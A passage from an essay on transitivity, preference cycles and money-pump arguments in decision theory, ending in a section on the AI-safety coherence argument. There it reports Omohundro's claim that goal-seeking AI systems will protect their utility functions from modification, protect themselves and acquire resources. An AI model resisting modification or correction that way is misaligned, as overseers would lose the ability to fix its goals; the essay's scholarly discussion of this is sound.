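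| Choice | Maurice takes | Maurice leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | H/R | R/H |
| Rome or mountaineering | R/M | M/R |
| Mountaineering or home | M/H | H/M |

The three choices now involve six options, each of which appears in only one choice. There are eight ways to choose one option from each pair. Two of these patterns are cycles without the labels, but all eight are consistent with transitivity once the labels are added, since we can give 1 to whatever Maurice takes and 0 to whatever he leaves without giving any option two different numbers. Each pattern fits exactly 90 of the 720 strict rankings of the six labelled options, so by this count no pattern is more consistent with transitivity than another.

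If people may split one option into several however they like, transitivity no longer rules out any choices. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem. The same problem arises for whole courses of behaviour, since any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories.

The axiom still applies to the six labelled options, and transitivity limits how Maurice's preferences over the 15 pairs they form can fit together. But he can face only three of those pairs. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, discusses a definition common in economics books, on which preferring A to B means that you would choose A if you had the choice. On that definition, it is hard to say what a preference between Hᵣ and M would be.

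Allowing a defender to split options without limit therefore makes transitivity too easy to satisfy. Maurice's preferences would no longer violate it, but neither would the choices of someone who picked holidays by tossing a coin.

### Which differences count?

Broome suggested two ways of restoring the axiom's content. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people split options as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between two versions of an option unless the difference makes a preference rational.

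Suppose looking like a coward is not a good reason to prefer one way of staying home to another. The individuation rule then treats staying home as a single option, and Maurice's preferences are cyclic. The indifference requirement allows two options, Hᵣ and Hₘ, but requires him to find them equally good. His ranking Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ violates this requirement, because it implies Hᵣ ≻ Hₘ by transitivity. He is therefore irrational under either rule. If looking like a coward *is* a good reason, both rules permit the distinction and Maurice is consistent. Mamou takes the individuation rule to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying home are the same, but this follows only if looking like a coward is not a good reason to prefer one to the other.

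Either rule solves the emptiness problem. If no one has reason to care about the differences the labels mark, the six labelled options reduce to three, and two of the eight patterns are cycles again.

On this approach, we can't tell whether someone's preferences are transitive without deciding what is worth caring about. Two observers might agree about everything Maurice chose and why, yet disagree about whether his preferences are intransitive, because only one of them thinks looking cowardly matters. This is awkward for a theory that was supposed to apply whatever people's aims are, and to count even a man who reliably picks the most painful option as rational.

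Broome thought that Maurice's case refuted a popular view of rationality. David Hume held that there is nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Broome's 1993 essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think no preferences are irrational, from moderate ones, who think some combinations of preferences are irrational but no single preference is. Many decision theorists are moderates, and Broome argues that their position is unstable. If they let Maurice split his options freely, transitivity places no limit on his choices, and they have become extreme. If they stop him, they have to call it irrational to prefer Hᵣ to Hₘ, but Humeans cannot call any single preference irrational.

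Anyone who applies the axiom already makes some judgements of this kind. Tversky showed students the same gambles week after week and treated them as the same options each time. He assumed that the date gave the students no reason to choose differently, and nobody objected. Most of the judgements required to apply transitivity are just as uncontroversial. Maurice's case is difficult because people disagree about how much it matters to look brave.

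### Asking the chooser

The philosopher James Dreier proposed in 1996 that whether Maurice's preferences are rational depends on what Maurice himself cares about. As Mamou reports the proposal, we should ask Maurice whether he cares how his choice relates to the option he turned down. If he does, he would prefer Hᵣ to M in a thought experiment, although he could never face that choice, and his preferences are rational. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't care, they are irrational. A Humean can accept this test because it doesn't depend on whether Maurice's concern is a good one.

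Mamou objects that the test can fail people who deserve to pass. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for other reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because being in Italy makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her special concern is about Rome, not about home, so she needn't prefer Hᵣ to M. If we split Rome instead, into Rome when home was available (Rₕ) and Rome when it wasn't (Rₘ), her ranking is

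Rₘ ≻ M ≻ H ≻ Rₕ,

which is transitive.

Dreier could ask about every option instead of only about home. Mamou replies that this would be far more demanding, and ten options would indeed produce 90 labelled ones. But Maurice only has to say what matters to him about the alternatives, not rank all 90.

Mamou's other counterexample, Alanis, is less convincing. She is like Mauricette, except that she enjoys staying home more when it spares her homesickness in Rome, so she prefers Hᵣ to M. Mamou thinks she passes the test but isn't properly justified by it. But how much she values home does depend on what she turned down, which seems to be just what Dreier was asking about.

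A more serious worry is that anyone could pass by claiming to care about the alternatives. But this claim can be checked, because a real concern affects other choices too. If Maurice hates to look like a coward, he should also go white-water rafting when the alternative is to stay home, and he should happily stay home if nobody will ever know that he turned the mountains down. A redescription that uses a general feature, such as refusing something frightening in public, can therefore be tested against other choices. The labels H/R and H/M can't be tested this way, because they only name the pair of options and imply nothing about rafting or secret invitations.

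Dreier's test also separates some of the other apparent cycles. The gambler who fears regret passes, because she minds what she missed. So does anyone who wants her choice to beat the option she rejected. Redescription helps much less with Fred, who weighed $4 differently in one step than in two. As Baumann describes him, he cares about the taste and price of his lunch, and a $6 saltimbocca tastes and costs the same whatever else is on the menu. The same is true of the self-torturer, whose pain and bank balance at setting 500 don't depend on which other setting she could have had. Tversky's students ignored small differences in the odds, and nothing suggests that they cared which gamble they were turning down. If any of these people are rational, that is a serious problem for transitivity as a requirement of rationality, because describing their options more fully doesn't remove the inconsistency.

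Temkin, who argued against the transitivity of "better than", held that the goodness of an outcome varies with the alternatives. If so, we could say of an outcome, as of Maurice's home, that its worth differs from one comparison to the next. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that this dependence gives intransitivity very little support, because on the most plausible readings it is necessary for "better than" to be intransitive but not sufficient.

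### Is choosing the description part of decision theory?

In reply to Broome, Mamou argues that any description of a decision problem comes with an assumption that it includes everything the agent cares about. When a textbook describes bets on the colour of a ball, for example, we assume that you care only about the money, not the colour. Maurice therefore can't endorse both descriptions of his holiday. His preferences are intransitive if the three-option description is complete, and consistent if the four-option one is. Decision theory can show what follows from each description, but Mamou leaves the choice between them to a separate theory of representation, which nobody has fully worked out.

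Mamou applies this to an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people choose how to respond to a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. Most prefer a programme that saves 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the same programmes are described by how many people will die, most prefer the gamble to the certainty that 400 will die. These answers are inconsistent only if "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome, which depends on whether the person cares about anything besides who lives and who dies.

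*On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems* (2018) considers procedures that start from a representation of the options and return a choice. It shows formally that such a procedure fits a single strict ranking exactly when its choice depends only on which options are available, not on how they are represented, and it also satisfies a version of property α. A shopper who takes the first acceptable item on a list fails the first condition, because reordering the list can change what she buys.

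Mamou's division of labour is sensible, but it mostly moves Broome's problem to the theory of representation, where someone still has to decide which descriptions are admissible. If we accept whatever description Maurice offers, transitivity is as empty as before, and if we reject some because the differences aren't worth caring about, we concede Broome's point. Mamou accepts that an argument against Humeans might succeed at this earlier stage, and claims only that decision theory by itself can't supply one. The philosopher Philip Pettit had reached a similar view in 1991. He argued that people are moved by the properties of outcomes, such as being polite or being expensive, and that decision theory must rely on our everyday understanding of why people act to determine which outcomes are the same.

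Dreier's test seems the best available compromise for predicting or advising people without judging their aims. It allows for strange concerns as long as people really have them. Someone who wants to know whether a preference is reasonable may well need Broome's stricter rule, but that rule can't be a neutral test of consistency.

### The last apple and the cup of tea

The economist Amartya Sen gave two examples in which whether a person chooses an option depends on what else is on offer. In the first, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a basket, though he would have taken one if there had been two. In the second, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but she would have gone home if he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine.

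Neither person is confused, but both violate property α, which requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. The guest takes an apple when there are two, but declines the same apple when it is the only one left. The woman goes home when offered tea or cocaine, but accepts tea when only tea is offered. Neither story contains a cycle, since each includes only one choice between two options.

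Mamou gives a variation on the fruit example that does form a cycle. A friend offers you two desserts and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples you politely take the small one. We can split the big apple into two options, as with Maurice's home: taking it and leaving an orange, and taking it and leaving the small apple.

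The tea example works differently, because the offer of cocaine tells the woman something about her host. We can keep her preferences fixed and let only her beliefs change. Say a pleasant tea is worth 10 to her, an afternoon in a drug den −20, and going home 0. Before the offer she thinks there is a 5% chance of the drug den, so the expected utility of tea is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5.

After the offer she puts the chance at 60%, and the expected utility is

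0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8.

She now prefers to go home, although she values each kind of afternoon as she did before. The apple case needs a different treatment, because the guest learns nothing new about apples. Taking the last one is a different act because it leaves nothing for anyone else.

Both redescriptions pass Dreier's test, and they also pass Broome's because manners and the risk of a nasty afternoon are good reasons. But the emptiness problem applies to α as much as to transitivity. Only six of the 24 possible choice patterns with three options satisfy α. If we label every option with its menu, no option appears on two menus, so all 24 patterns satisfy α.

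Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In a later essay, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, he answered yes. A defender of α can describe the options using only facts that anyone can check, such as that an apple is the last in the basket, but has to know what people value to decide which facts to include. Anyone can also check that an apple was on the left side of the basket. We include the first fact and leave out the second because we know that people care about leaving some fruit for others, and we couldn't learn that from their choices alone.

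### Relief before the pain and during it

During her pregnancy, the woman in labour had refused pain relief for the delivery, when she knew she would be in pain. Her refusal and her later request were therefore about the same option, "relief during the pain". Treating "relief before the pain" as a different option does not seem to remove the inconsistency.

Someone who has just finished breakfast and doesn't want dinner really does have the problem that redescription solves. Write u(x, s) for the value of having x in state s. Then

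u(dinner, hungry) > u(nothing, hungry), and
u(nothing, full) > u(dinner, full).

These two facts explain why he turns down food at nine in the morning and wants it at eight in the evening, and he agrees with both at both times. Once the description of the options includes his state, he has one ranking that stays the same all day.

The woman's two rankings disagree even when the description includes her state. Write uₚ for her values during pregnancy and uₗ for her values in labour:

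uₚ(no relief, in pain) > uₚ(relief, in pain), but
uₗ(relief, in pain) > uₗ(no relief, in pain).

The options on the two lines are identical. Adding more detail about the delivery won't remove the inconsistency, because whatever we add to one line belongs on the other too.

We could still treat "relief, as judged in pregnancy" and "relief, as judged in labour" as different options by including the date of the preference in each. This brings back the emptiness problem, because nobody could then ever change her mind about anything. It would also make her request for an empty gas cupboard impossible to understand. She wants to stop her later self from having what her later self will ask for, and her earlier and later selves could not disagree about relief if they were judging different options.

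Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, warns welfare economists against a closely related mistake, which is assuming that whatever causes a person's preference is also part of what she prefers. Pain during childbirth can be both a cause of a preference and part of its object. Relief is worth having because of the pain, so the pain belongs in the description of the option. But pain may also change how she weighs relief against an unmedicated birth, and that effect belongs in the explanation of why her preferences changed.

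Describing the options more fully can help remove the inconsistency if a woman misjudged how painful labour would be, because relief from the pain she imagined and relief from much worse pain are different options. But misjudgement probably doesn't fully explain the change in preference, since the women in Christensen-Szalanski's study returned to their earlier preference after giving birth.

It is more accurate to date the preference than the option. She then has one transitive ranking during pregnancy and another in labour. The options stay the same, so we can still say that the two rankings conflict about a single event and ask which one her obstetrician should follow.

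## Can an agent with inconsistent preferences be exploited?

Some preferences remain inconsistent even when the options are described more fully, and defenders of transitivity need a reason to count these inconsistencies as faults. Most often, they argue that such preferences can cost people money. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves him worse off by his own preferences than he needed to be.

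The usual example of an exploited agent is the job candidate from 1955, who prefers a full professorship (A) to an associate one (B), B to an assistant one (C), and C, which pays the most, to A. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson has the candidate start with contract A in a dean's office. The dean charges him $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate accepts each trade because he prefers the contract he is offered to the one he has. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and because he still prefers C to A, the dean can repeat the trades.

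A single payment is enough for the argument. Suppose the first two swaps are free and only the last, from B to A, costs $20. If the candidate prefers A to B at all, there is some sum he could pay and still prefer A, and we can assume $20 is small enough. He then ends up with A⁻, which is contract A with $20 less in his pocket, when he could have kept A by refusing every trade.

### Looking ahead

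The candidate treated each offer as if it were the last, which decision theorists call myopic choice. Planning doesn't help him if he is a naive planner, who picks an acceptable outcome from those he could reach and pursues it without asking whether he will stick to the plan. He might plan to stop at B, but once he holds B he will prefer A⁻ and trade again.

Now suppose he knows all three offers in advance and starts by working out what he would do at the last one. He uses that answer to decide about the second offer, and then does the same for the first. This is backward induction, and people who choose this way are called sophisticated.

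| Offer | If he accepts, he ends with | If he refuses, he ends with | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: B for A⁻ | A⁻ | B | Accept |
| Second: C for B | A⁻, since he would accept the third offer | C | Refuse |
| First: A for C | C, since he would refuse the second offer | A | Accept |

At the second offer he compares C with A⁻. He prefers C to A, so he presumably also prefers C to A with $20 less. He therefore takes the first swap and refuses the second. He has paid nothing and holds C, which he prefers to the contract he started with.

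So the standard money pump works only on people who don't look ahead or don't know which trades they will be offered. Their losses are weak evidence that their preferences are irrational, since anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do.

In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a money pump that works on people with foresight. The dean still makes three offers, but he repeats any offer that the candidate refuses. If the candidate accepts C at the start, he can no longer keep it by refusing B, because the dean will offer B again and the candidate will take it. He can then end only with A⁻ or B, and he prefers A⁻. If he refuses C at the start, he ends with B, by similar reasoning. His first choice is therefore between A⁻ and B, so he accepts C and ends up paying.

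A weakness of this version is that it requires the candidate to expect that he would choose rationally even after making a mistake. But someone who has just chosen irrationally may have less reason to trust himself to do so. If he expects to make certain further mistakes, his calculation changes and he can avoid being exploited.

### Paying first

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoided this problem in 2020 by putting the payment at the beginning. The candidate holds A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as he accepts one:

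1. Pay $20 and keep A, which leaves him with A⁻.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

If he refuses all three offers, he keeps A for free. But at the third offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A. So the second offer would be a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A⁻ and B, so he pays the $20.

He gets nothing for the money except an end to the offers. He pays because he foresees that he would otherwise swap A for B, and he would rather lose $20 than make that swap.

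Because the dealings end with the first acceptance, the argument doesn't depend on what he would do after a mistake. Suppose he reaches the third offer without having made a mistake. He is still rational, so he takes C. But then refusing B was a mistake, since he prefers B to C. So he can't reach the third offer without a mistake. Now suppose he reaches the second offer without a mistake. Refusing B would be a mistake, so he accepts it. But then refusing to pay the $20 was a mistake, since he prefers A⁻ to B.

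The dean can also make the candidate pay more. Suppose the candidate's preference cycle stays the same when an equal sum is subtracted from every contract. The dean can then make three more offers before the others: A less $40, then B less $20, then C less $20. The candidate would otherwise end up with A less $20. He prefers C less $20 to A less $20, B less $20 to C less $20, and A less $40 to B less $20, so he now pays $40 at the start. Gustafsson raises the payment above $1,000,000 by adding enough extra offers.

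### What the argument assumes

The candidate must know every offer in advance, the dean must know nothing relevant that the candidate doesn't, and the candidate's preferences must stay the same throughout. Otherwise, his loss might be due to ignorance or a change of mind instead of his cyclic preferences.

Gustafsson also holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on, an assumption called decision-tree separability. When the candidate holds B and can trade it for A⁻, it doesn't matter that he once had A for free, because that option is no longer available.

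Two further principles connect the loss with irrationality. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free by refusing every offer. The second is that rationality doesn't depend on luck, so preferences that would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational even if that situation never arises. So it doesn't matter that few deans behave like this one, and Gustafsson doesn't claim that cyclic preferences do people much harm in practice.

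The offers must be possible, though, and Maurice could never face a choice between mountaineering and "home, when Rome was the only alternative". Gustafsson answers that Maurice may reasonably care about being a coward but not about the list of alternatives as such. If so, it is enough to offer him a choice between mountaineering and an evening at home that isn't cowardly, which is possible.

### Is being exploitable the same as being irrational?

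The philosopher David Lewis discussed this question for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to someone whose probabilities are inconsistent. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) quotes his remark that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that you can refuse to deal with any you meet. For Lewis, the fault is that you hold two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, and the possible loss only reveals this.

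In 2013 Gustafsson made a similar argument about cycles, but without any trades. The candidate chooses once from A, B and C together, and whichever contract he picks, he prefers another one. Levy objects that preferences between pairs don't determine what someone prefers from a set of three. Maurice could happily choose Rome from his three options, because going to Rome isn't cowardly. Someone else could pick at random and not feel dissatisfied. This seems a fair objection to the single-choice argument, but a weaker one against the pump in which payment comes first, because once the candidate has predicted his later choices there, every decision he makes is between two outcomes.

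People with consistent preferences can also face offers that seem to exploit them. In one example, you receive an endless series of offers, each adding to your money. You may stop at any time and keep what you have, but if you accept every offer, you must return everything and pay a fee. Anyone who likes money seems to have a reason to accept each offer, but accepting them all means losing the fee. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require you to accept them all, because if you foresaw that you would, you would refuse the first. He admits that wherever you stop, you could have had more, so he counts paying for what you could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not missing out on a gain.

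### Noticing the pattern and sticking to a plan

The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that the candidate might see what the dean is doing and refuse to trade any more. That would protect him from paying $20 over and over, but it doesn't help when payment comes first. He then pays only once, so there is no pattern to notice, and he pays because he knows the whole arrangement from the start.

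Edward McClennen's answer is resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and following it even when you would have chosen differently without it. A resolute candidate plans to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps A without paying anything.

People new to the argument often make a related complaint, that the pump works only on agents without memory. They argue that an agent need not pay if he remembers what he gave up, or if he has looked through all the possible paths and ruled out those that end in A⁻. But under separability the agent can remember everything, though his memories give him no reason to choose one remaining option over another. The complaint is therefore best understood as a defence of resolute choice, and it succeeds only if an earlier plan can be such a reason.

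Gustafsson asks why the resolute candidate would keep A at the third offer when he could swap it for C. He may no longer prefer C, because adopting the plan changed his preferences. In that case he escaped by giving up his cyclic preferences, and in Gustafsson's words "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Or the plan may make him unable to accept C. But then he had an extra option at the start, to bind himself to the plan, and the dean could make that option expensive. Or he may care about keeping to his plans, and so prefer "A, having kept my plan" to "C, having broken it". This redescribes the outcomes again, and Gustafsson replies that merely having adopted a plan gives the candidate no reason to care about it.

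The remaining possibility is that the candidate still prefers C but keeps A. Gustafsson calls this irrational because the candidate is choosing against his preference, all things considered. The plan may have served his ends when he made it, but it no longer does at the third offer.

This is the least convincing of the replies. The resolute candidate keeps both his contract and his $20, which he prefers to having the contract without the money. It is odd to call him irrational while excusing payment as what his preferences require. But Gustafsson is right that resolve has a drawback, since a candidate with cyclic preferences who faces these offers must either pay or not act on one of his preferences. Tenenbaum and Raffman reached a similar conclusion about the self-torturer.

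In 2017 the philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested a milder rule, under which an agent never takes an avoidable step that may lead to an outcome they wouldn't choose from the full list. Nobody would choose A⁻ from a list that also includes A, so the candidate refuses to pay.

Gustafsson answers with a pump that adds a lottery. Suppose the candidate has a ticket that gives him an equal chance of each contract. The dean offers to leave him alone if he pays $20 now. If he refuses, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer, for $40, to swap the contract he won for the one he prefers to it: C if he won A, A if he won B, and B if he won C. If the candidate's preferences are strong enough, he knows he will accept the swap.

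Refusing to pay now therefore gives him an equal chance of each contract, less $40, while paying now gives him the same chances, less $20. So he pays the $20, although he could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both times. Ahmed's rule can't prevent this, because neither course he expects to follow leads to something he would choose from the full list.

This last step assumes the candidate judges a ticket by how likely it is to yield each contract. The regretful gambler compared gambles one result at a time. Someone like her would rather wait for the draw, because every swap then looks like an improvement. But waiting costs her $40 instead of $20 and leaves her with the same chance of each contract.

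### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

The coffee drinker's preferences are intransitive but not cyclic, so the dean's offers don't work on her. She can't taste the difference between cups a and b or between cups b and c, but she prefers a to c. In 2010 Gustafsson found a way to turn such preferences into a cycle by replacing the cups with bets on a roulette wheel.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
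|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

If the ball lands on red or blue, bets 1 and 2 give her cups that taste the same, but on green, bet 2 gives her a and bet 1 gives her c. Bet 2 is never worse and sometimes better, so she should prefer it. She should also prefer bet 3 to bet 2 because of what happens on blue, and bet 1 to bet 3 because of what happens on red. These preferences are cyclic, so the dean can exploit her with a money pump.

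Mongin (2012) objects in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the person who designs the bets can't control how likely the drinker thinks each colour is. If the drinker is certain that the ball won't land on red, she has no reason to prefer bet 1 to bet 3, and the cycle disappears.

Mongin's deeper objection is that what people prefer may depend on which event occurs. He imagines a climber who doesn't know how fit he will be in a year and is choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061). All three will bore him equally if he is in excellent shape, and all three will be equally awful if he is in poor shape. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if he is moderately fit, and even then he will be indifferent between mountains of similar height. If these three levels of fitness replace the three colours, he has a preference between bets 1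 and 2 but is indifferent between the other pairs, so there is no cycle.

Mongin argues that betting on a roulette wheel wouldn't entirely solve this, because the climber would still be uncertain about his fitness whatever colour came up. He concludes that the extended pump is valid but limited in scope. The limitation matters more for climbers than for coffee drinkers, whose preferences about sugar rarely depend on the outcome of the bet.

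Gustafsson now also offers a version that breaks the ties with small payments instead of bets. Suppose the drinker would pay more than two cents to have a instead of c. Then she prefers a minus two cents to c. She is indifferent between c and b, so she prefers c to b minus one cent. She is also indifferent between b and a, so she prefers b minus one cent to a minus two cents. These three preferences form a cycle.

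The argument assumes that even a tiny payment breaks a tie, which Gustafsson acknowledges is a limited form of transitivity. If a cent doesn't break the tie, he suggests treating the drinker like someone who has no preference between the two cups.

### When a preference is missing

Jane has no preference between about £10 and a small chance of winning £15,000. Suppose she has £10.01. Someone offers to swap it for the gamble and then offers to swap the gamble for £10. She has no preference against either trade. If she makes both, she ends up with £10 when she could have kept £10.01.

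However, Jane doesn't have to make both trades. She might keep the gamble, in which case she has lost nothing by her own preferences. If she is cautious, she can also refuse the first offer, because accepting it might leave her with £10, which is worse than the £10.01 she has, and can't lead to anything she prefers to £10.01.

Gustafsson turns this caution against her in a longer pump. Suppose she has £10.02 and knows that she will get up to four offers, which stop as soon as she accepts one:

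1. Pay a penny and keep £10.01.
2. Pay two pence and keep £10.
3. Swap her money for the gamble.
4. Swap her money for the gamble less a penny.

At the fourth offer, she has no preference and might do either. At the third offer, refusing could therefore leave her with the gamble less a penny, so she would cautiously take the whole gamble. At the second, she would have no preference between £10 and the gamble, and might take the £10. At the first, refusing might then leave her with £10, and she doesn't expect refusing to lead to anything she prefers to £10.01, so she pays the penny.

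A simple policy also blocks this pump. In the version that *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) uses against the coherence argument, the agent never settles for an option if she prefers one she has already turned down. In the short pump, Jane gave up £10.01, so she won't then accept £10. In the longer one, she can safely refuse the first offer. Having turned down £10.01, she won't take £10, and if she turns down the gamble, she won't take the gamble less a penny. She ends with either £10.02 or the gamble, and she doesn't prefer £10.01 to either.

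The policy requires Jane to remember what she has turned down, but it never requires her to act against a preference. The candidate does act against one when he resolutely keeps A, because he wants C more. Jane has no preference between keeping the gamble and taking £10, so she can let her past choices decide.

Gustafsson objects that she could break the policy without being irrational. At the fourth offer she doesn't prefer £10.02 to the gamble less a penny, and the whole gamble is no longer available. If separability is correct, it shouldn't matter that she turned it down. But the policy only has to be permissible, not required, to show that someone with missing preferences can avoid losses without violating the preferences she has. The money pump against incomplete preferences is therefore less persuasive than the one against cyclic preferences.

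The policy doesn't prevent every dominated strategy, because it only considers options Jane has already turned down. Suppose she has £10 and can swap it for the gamble, and then swap the gamble for £10.01. If she refuses the first swap, she keeps £10 when she could have had £10.01. The policy permits this because she hasn't yet been offered the £10.01, so she hasn't turned it down. To avoid this outcome, she must also look ahead and rule out any series of choices that ends worse than another she could make.

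### Paying to lock the cupboard and paying to open it

Schelling's woman in labour has no cyclic or missing preferences, but a hospital could still charge her for changing her mind. Suppose it charges her $5 during pregnancy to lock the gas away and $50 in labour to unlock it. If she pays both, she gets relief but loses $55, when she could have had relief for free. Her rankings during pregnancy and in labour differ about relief, but both put keeping the $55 above losing it, so her strategy is dominated under either ranking.

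The outcome depends on how she plans and on the lock. The table applies if relief is worth more than $50 to her during labour and going without it is worth more than $5 to her beforehand.

| Planner | If $50 opens the lock | If nothing opens the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: expects to refuse the gas | Buys no lock; relief, $0 | Buys no lock; relief, $0 |
| Half-naive: expects to ask for the gas but not to pay for it | Pays twice; relief, −$55 | Pays once; no relief, −$5 |
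| Sophisticated: predicts her choices correctly | Buys no lock; relief, $0 | Pays once; no relief, −$5 |
| Resolute: refuses the gas as planned | Buys no lock; no relief, $0 | Buys no lock; no relief, $0 |

The fully naive woman loses no money, because she sees no need for a lock. The woman who loses $55 knows she needs one but doesn't see that the one she buys won't hold. A woman with complete foresight avoids the useless lock and pays $5 for a reliable one, which makes her go without the gas. She could have done that for free if she had been able to trust herself. Only the resolute woman gets the birth she planned without paying, but in labour she must act against what she wants at that moment, which is more painful for her than keeping the wrong contract is for the candidate.

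It would be harsh to call the $5 loss irrational. The philosopher Brian Hedden has compared losses over time to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. Nobody infers from this that either player has irrational preferences. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma depends on the players wanting different things, whereas the candidate wants the same things at every offer. His reply works for the candidate but not for the woman, whose earlier and later rankings conflict. Her $5 loss results from that conflict, so it doesn't show that anything is wrong with either ranking.

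Childbirth is also too rare for a hospital to earn much this way. A preference that reverses every day would earn more. If a brother had charged the young Schelling a nickel each evening to take away his extra blanket and a dime each night to bring it back, the brother could have made 15 cents a day until Schelling realized what was happening.

### Pumping people in the laboratory

The person who chose a safe gamble over a long shot, but priced the safe gamble at $5 and the long shot at $6, could be exploited with a money pump. If she is willing to buy as well as sell at her prices, an experimenter can sell her the long shot for $6, let her swap it for the safe gamble, and buy that back for $5. She then has no gamble and $1 less than she started with.

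In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) tested this kind of trading on people. When participants' prices contradicted their choices, the experimenters traded against them and took their money. These preference reversals became less frequent as the trading went on.

This shows that people can learn to stop losing money, but not necessarily that they had cyclic preferences and gave them up. Overpricing the long shot probably explains most such reversals, and someone who loses $1 each round because her price is too high can just lower it. The experiment also penalised inconsistency directly, which ordinary markets seldom do.

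Preference reversals can also fade without a money pump, though. In experiments with second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, participants showed reversals in the first round, but after five rounds their bids were generally consistent with their choices. In other experiments, reversals disappeared when participants watched the gambles played out many times before deciding. Experience with the gambles may therefore be enough to correct at least this kind of inconsistency.

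Gustafsson isn't troubled by evidence that people don't let others exploit them indefinitely. If they change their preferences to stop the losses, they have accepted the conclusion of the money-pump argument. But someone hasn't accepted it if she stops only because she has learned to avoid a particular experimenter.

### Pumping households through their groceries

Outside the laboratory, economists can estimate how much a trader could have made from people's ordinary purchases. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1 in the first week, and a shopper buys two apples and one pear for $5, when one apple and two pears would have cost $4. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys one apple and two pears for $5, when her first basket would have cost $4.

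Each week she chose a basket when she could have afforded the other one, so her purchases reveal contradictory preferences. A trader who starts with two apples and a pear can profit from this. In the first week he sells her his basket for $5 and buys the other basket from the shop for $4. In the second week he sells her that basket for $5 and replaces his original one for $4. He makes $2, or 20% of what she spent. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) describes a two-period money pump of the same form, with a gain of 1 in each period.

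Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measured how badly a household's purchases conflict by the amount of money a trader could extract from it. They applied this measure to a panel of households' food purchases over time. The households often made conflicting purchases, but the amounts a trader could have extracted were mostly small. After allowing for errors in the data, Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. In an earlier working paper, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (2010), they concluded that most households are not fully rational but come close.

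A small loss doesn't always mean a small inconsistency, because the loss also depends on how much prices change. If the more expensive fruit costs $1.05 and the cheaper one costs $1, the same shopper makes the same contradictory choices, but the trader gains only ten cents on purchases of $6.20, or about 1.6%. A household could choose quite erratically and still lose little if food prices are stable.

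However, many of the contradictions may have causes other than cyclic preferences. A family may buy different food because it has guests or because someone is ill. Economists also group foods into broad categories to make the data manageable, which can create contradictions that weren't in the original purchases. We therefore can't infer from these records how many households have cyclic preferences, only that most would have lost little to a trader who exploited their choices.

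*Revealed preference with optimal transport* also treats avoiding a money pump and maximising utility as separate standards of rationality. A person can meet the second without meeting the first. Suppose someone buys three bags of coffee at $2 each just after payday, and one bag at $1 the next week, when she is short of money. She spends $7, but would have spent only $5 if she had bought one bag the first week and three the second, so a trader who made the opposite purchases could have gained $2. Her choices are still consistent with maximising utility, because she couldn't afford three bags in the second week.

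## Are consistent preferences the mark of a goal-directed agent?

Philosophers use money pumps to argue about what rationality requires, but some researchers in AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from advanced AI, use them to predict how such systems will behave. They argue that a highly capable system won't throw away things it values, so it will have consistent preferences, and that a system with consistent preferences will pursue goals. If they are right, we can predict this about future systems without knowing how anyone will build them.

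### The coherence argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of this argument, claiming that goal-seeking systems which can improve themselves will come to represent their goals as utility functions and behave roughly like the rational agents of economic theory. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he illustrates why with a chess program that should also play checkers. Each time it acts, it needs a way to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function provides one. He also argued that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Such a system would be hard to correct if someone had given it the wrong goals.

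The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case for consistency at greater length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He starts with a money pump, in which cyclic preferences about pizza toppings cost him a penny and leave him with the slice he began with. Yudkowsky presents this as one of a large family of results, each linking a kind of inconsistency to a way of defeating your own purposes. He thinks that together they support expected utility.

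The full argument has five steps:

1. An agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility theory will pursue dominated strategies in some situations.
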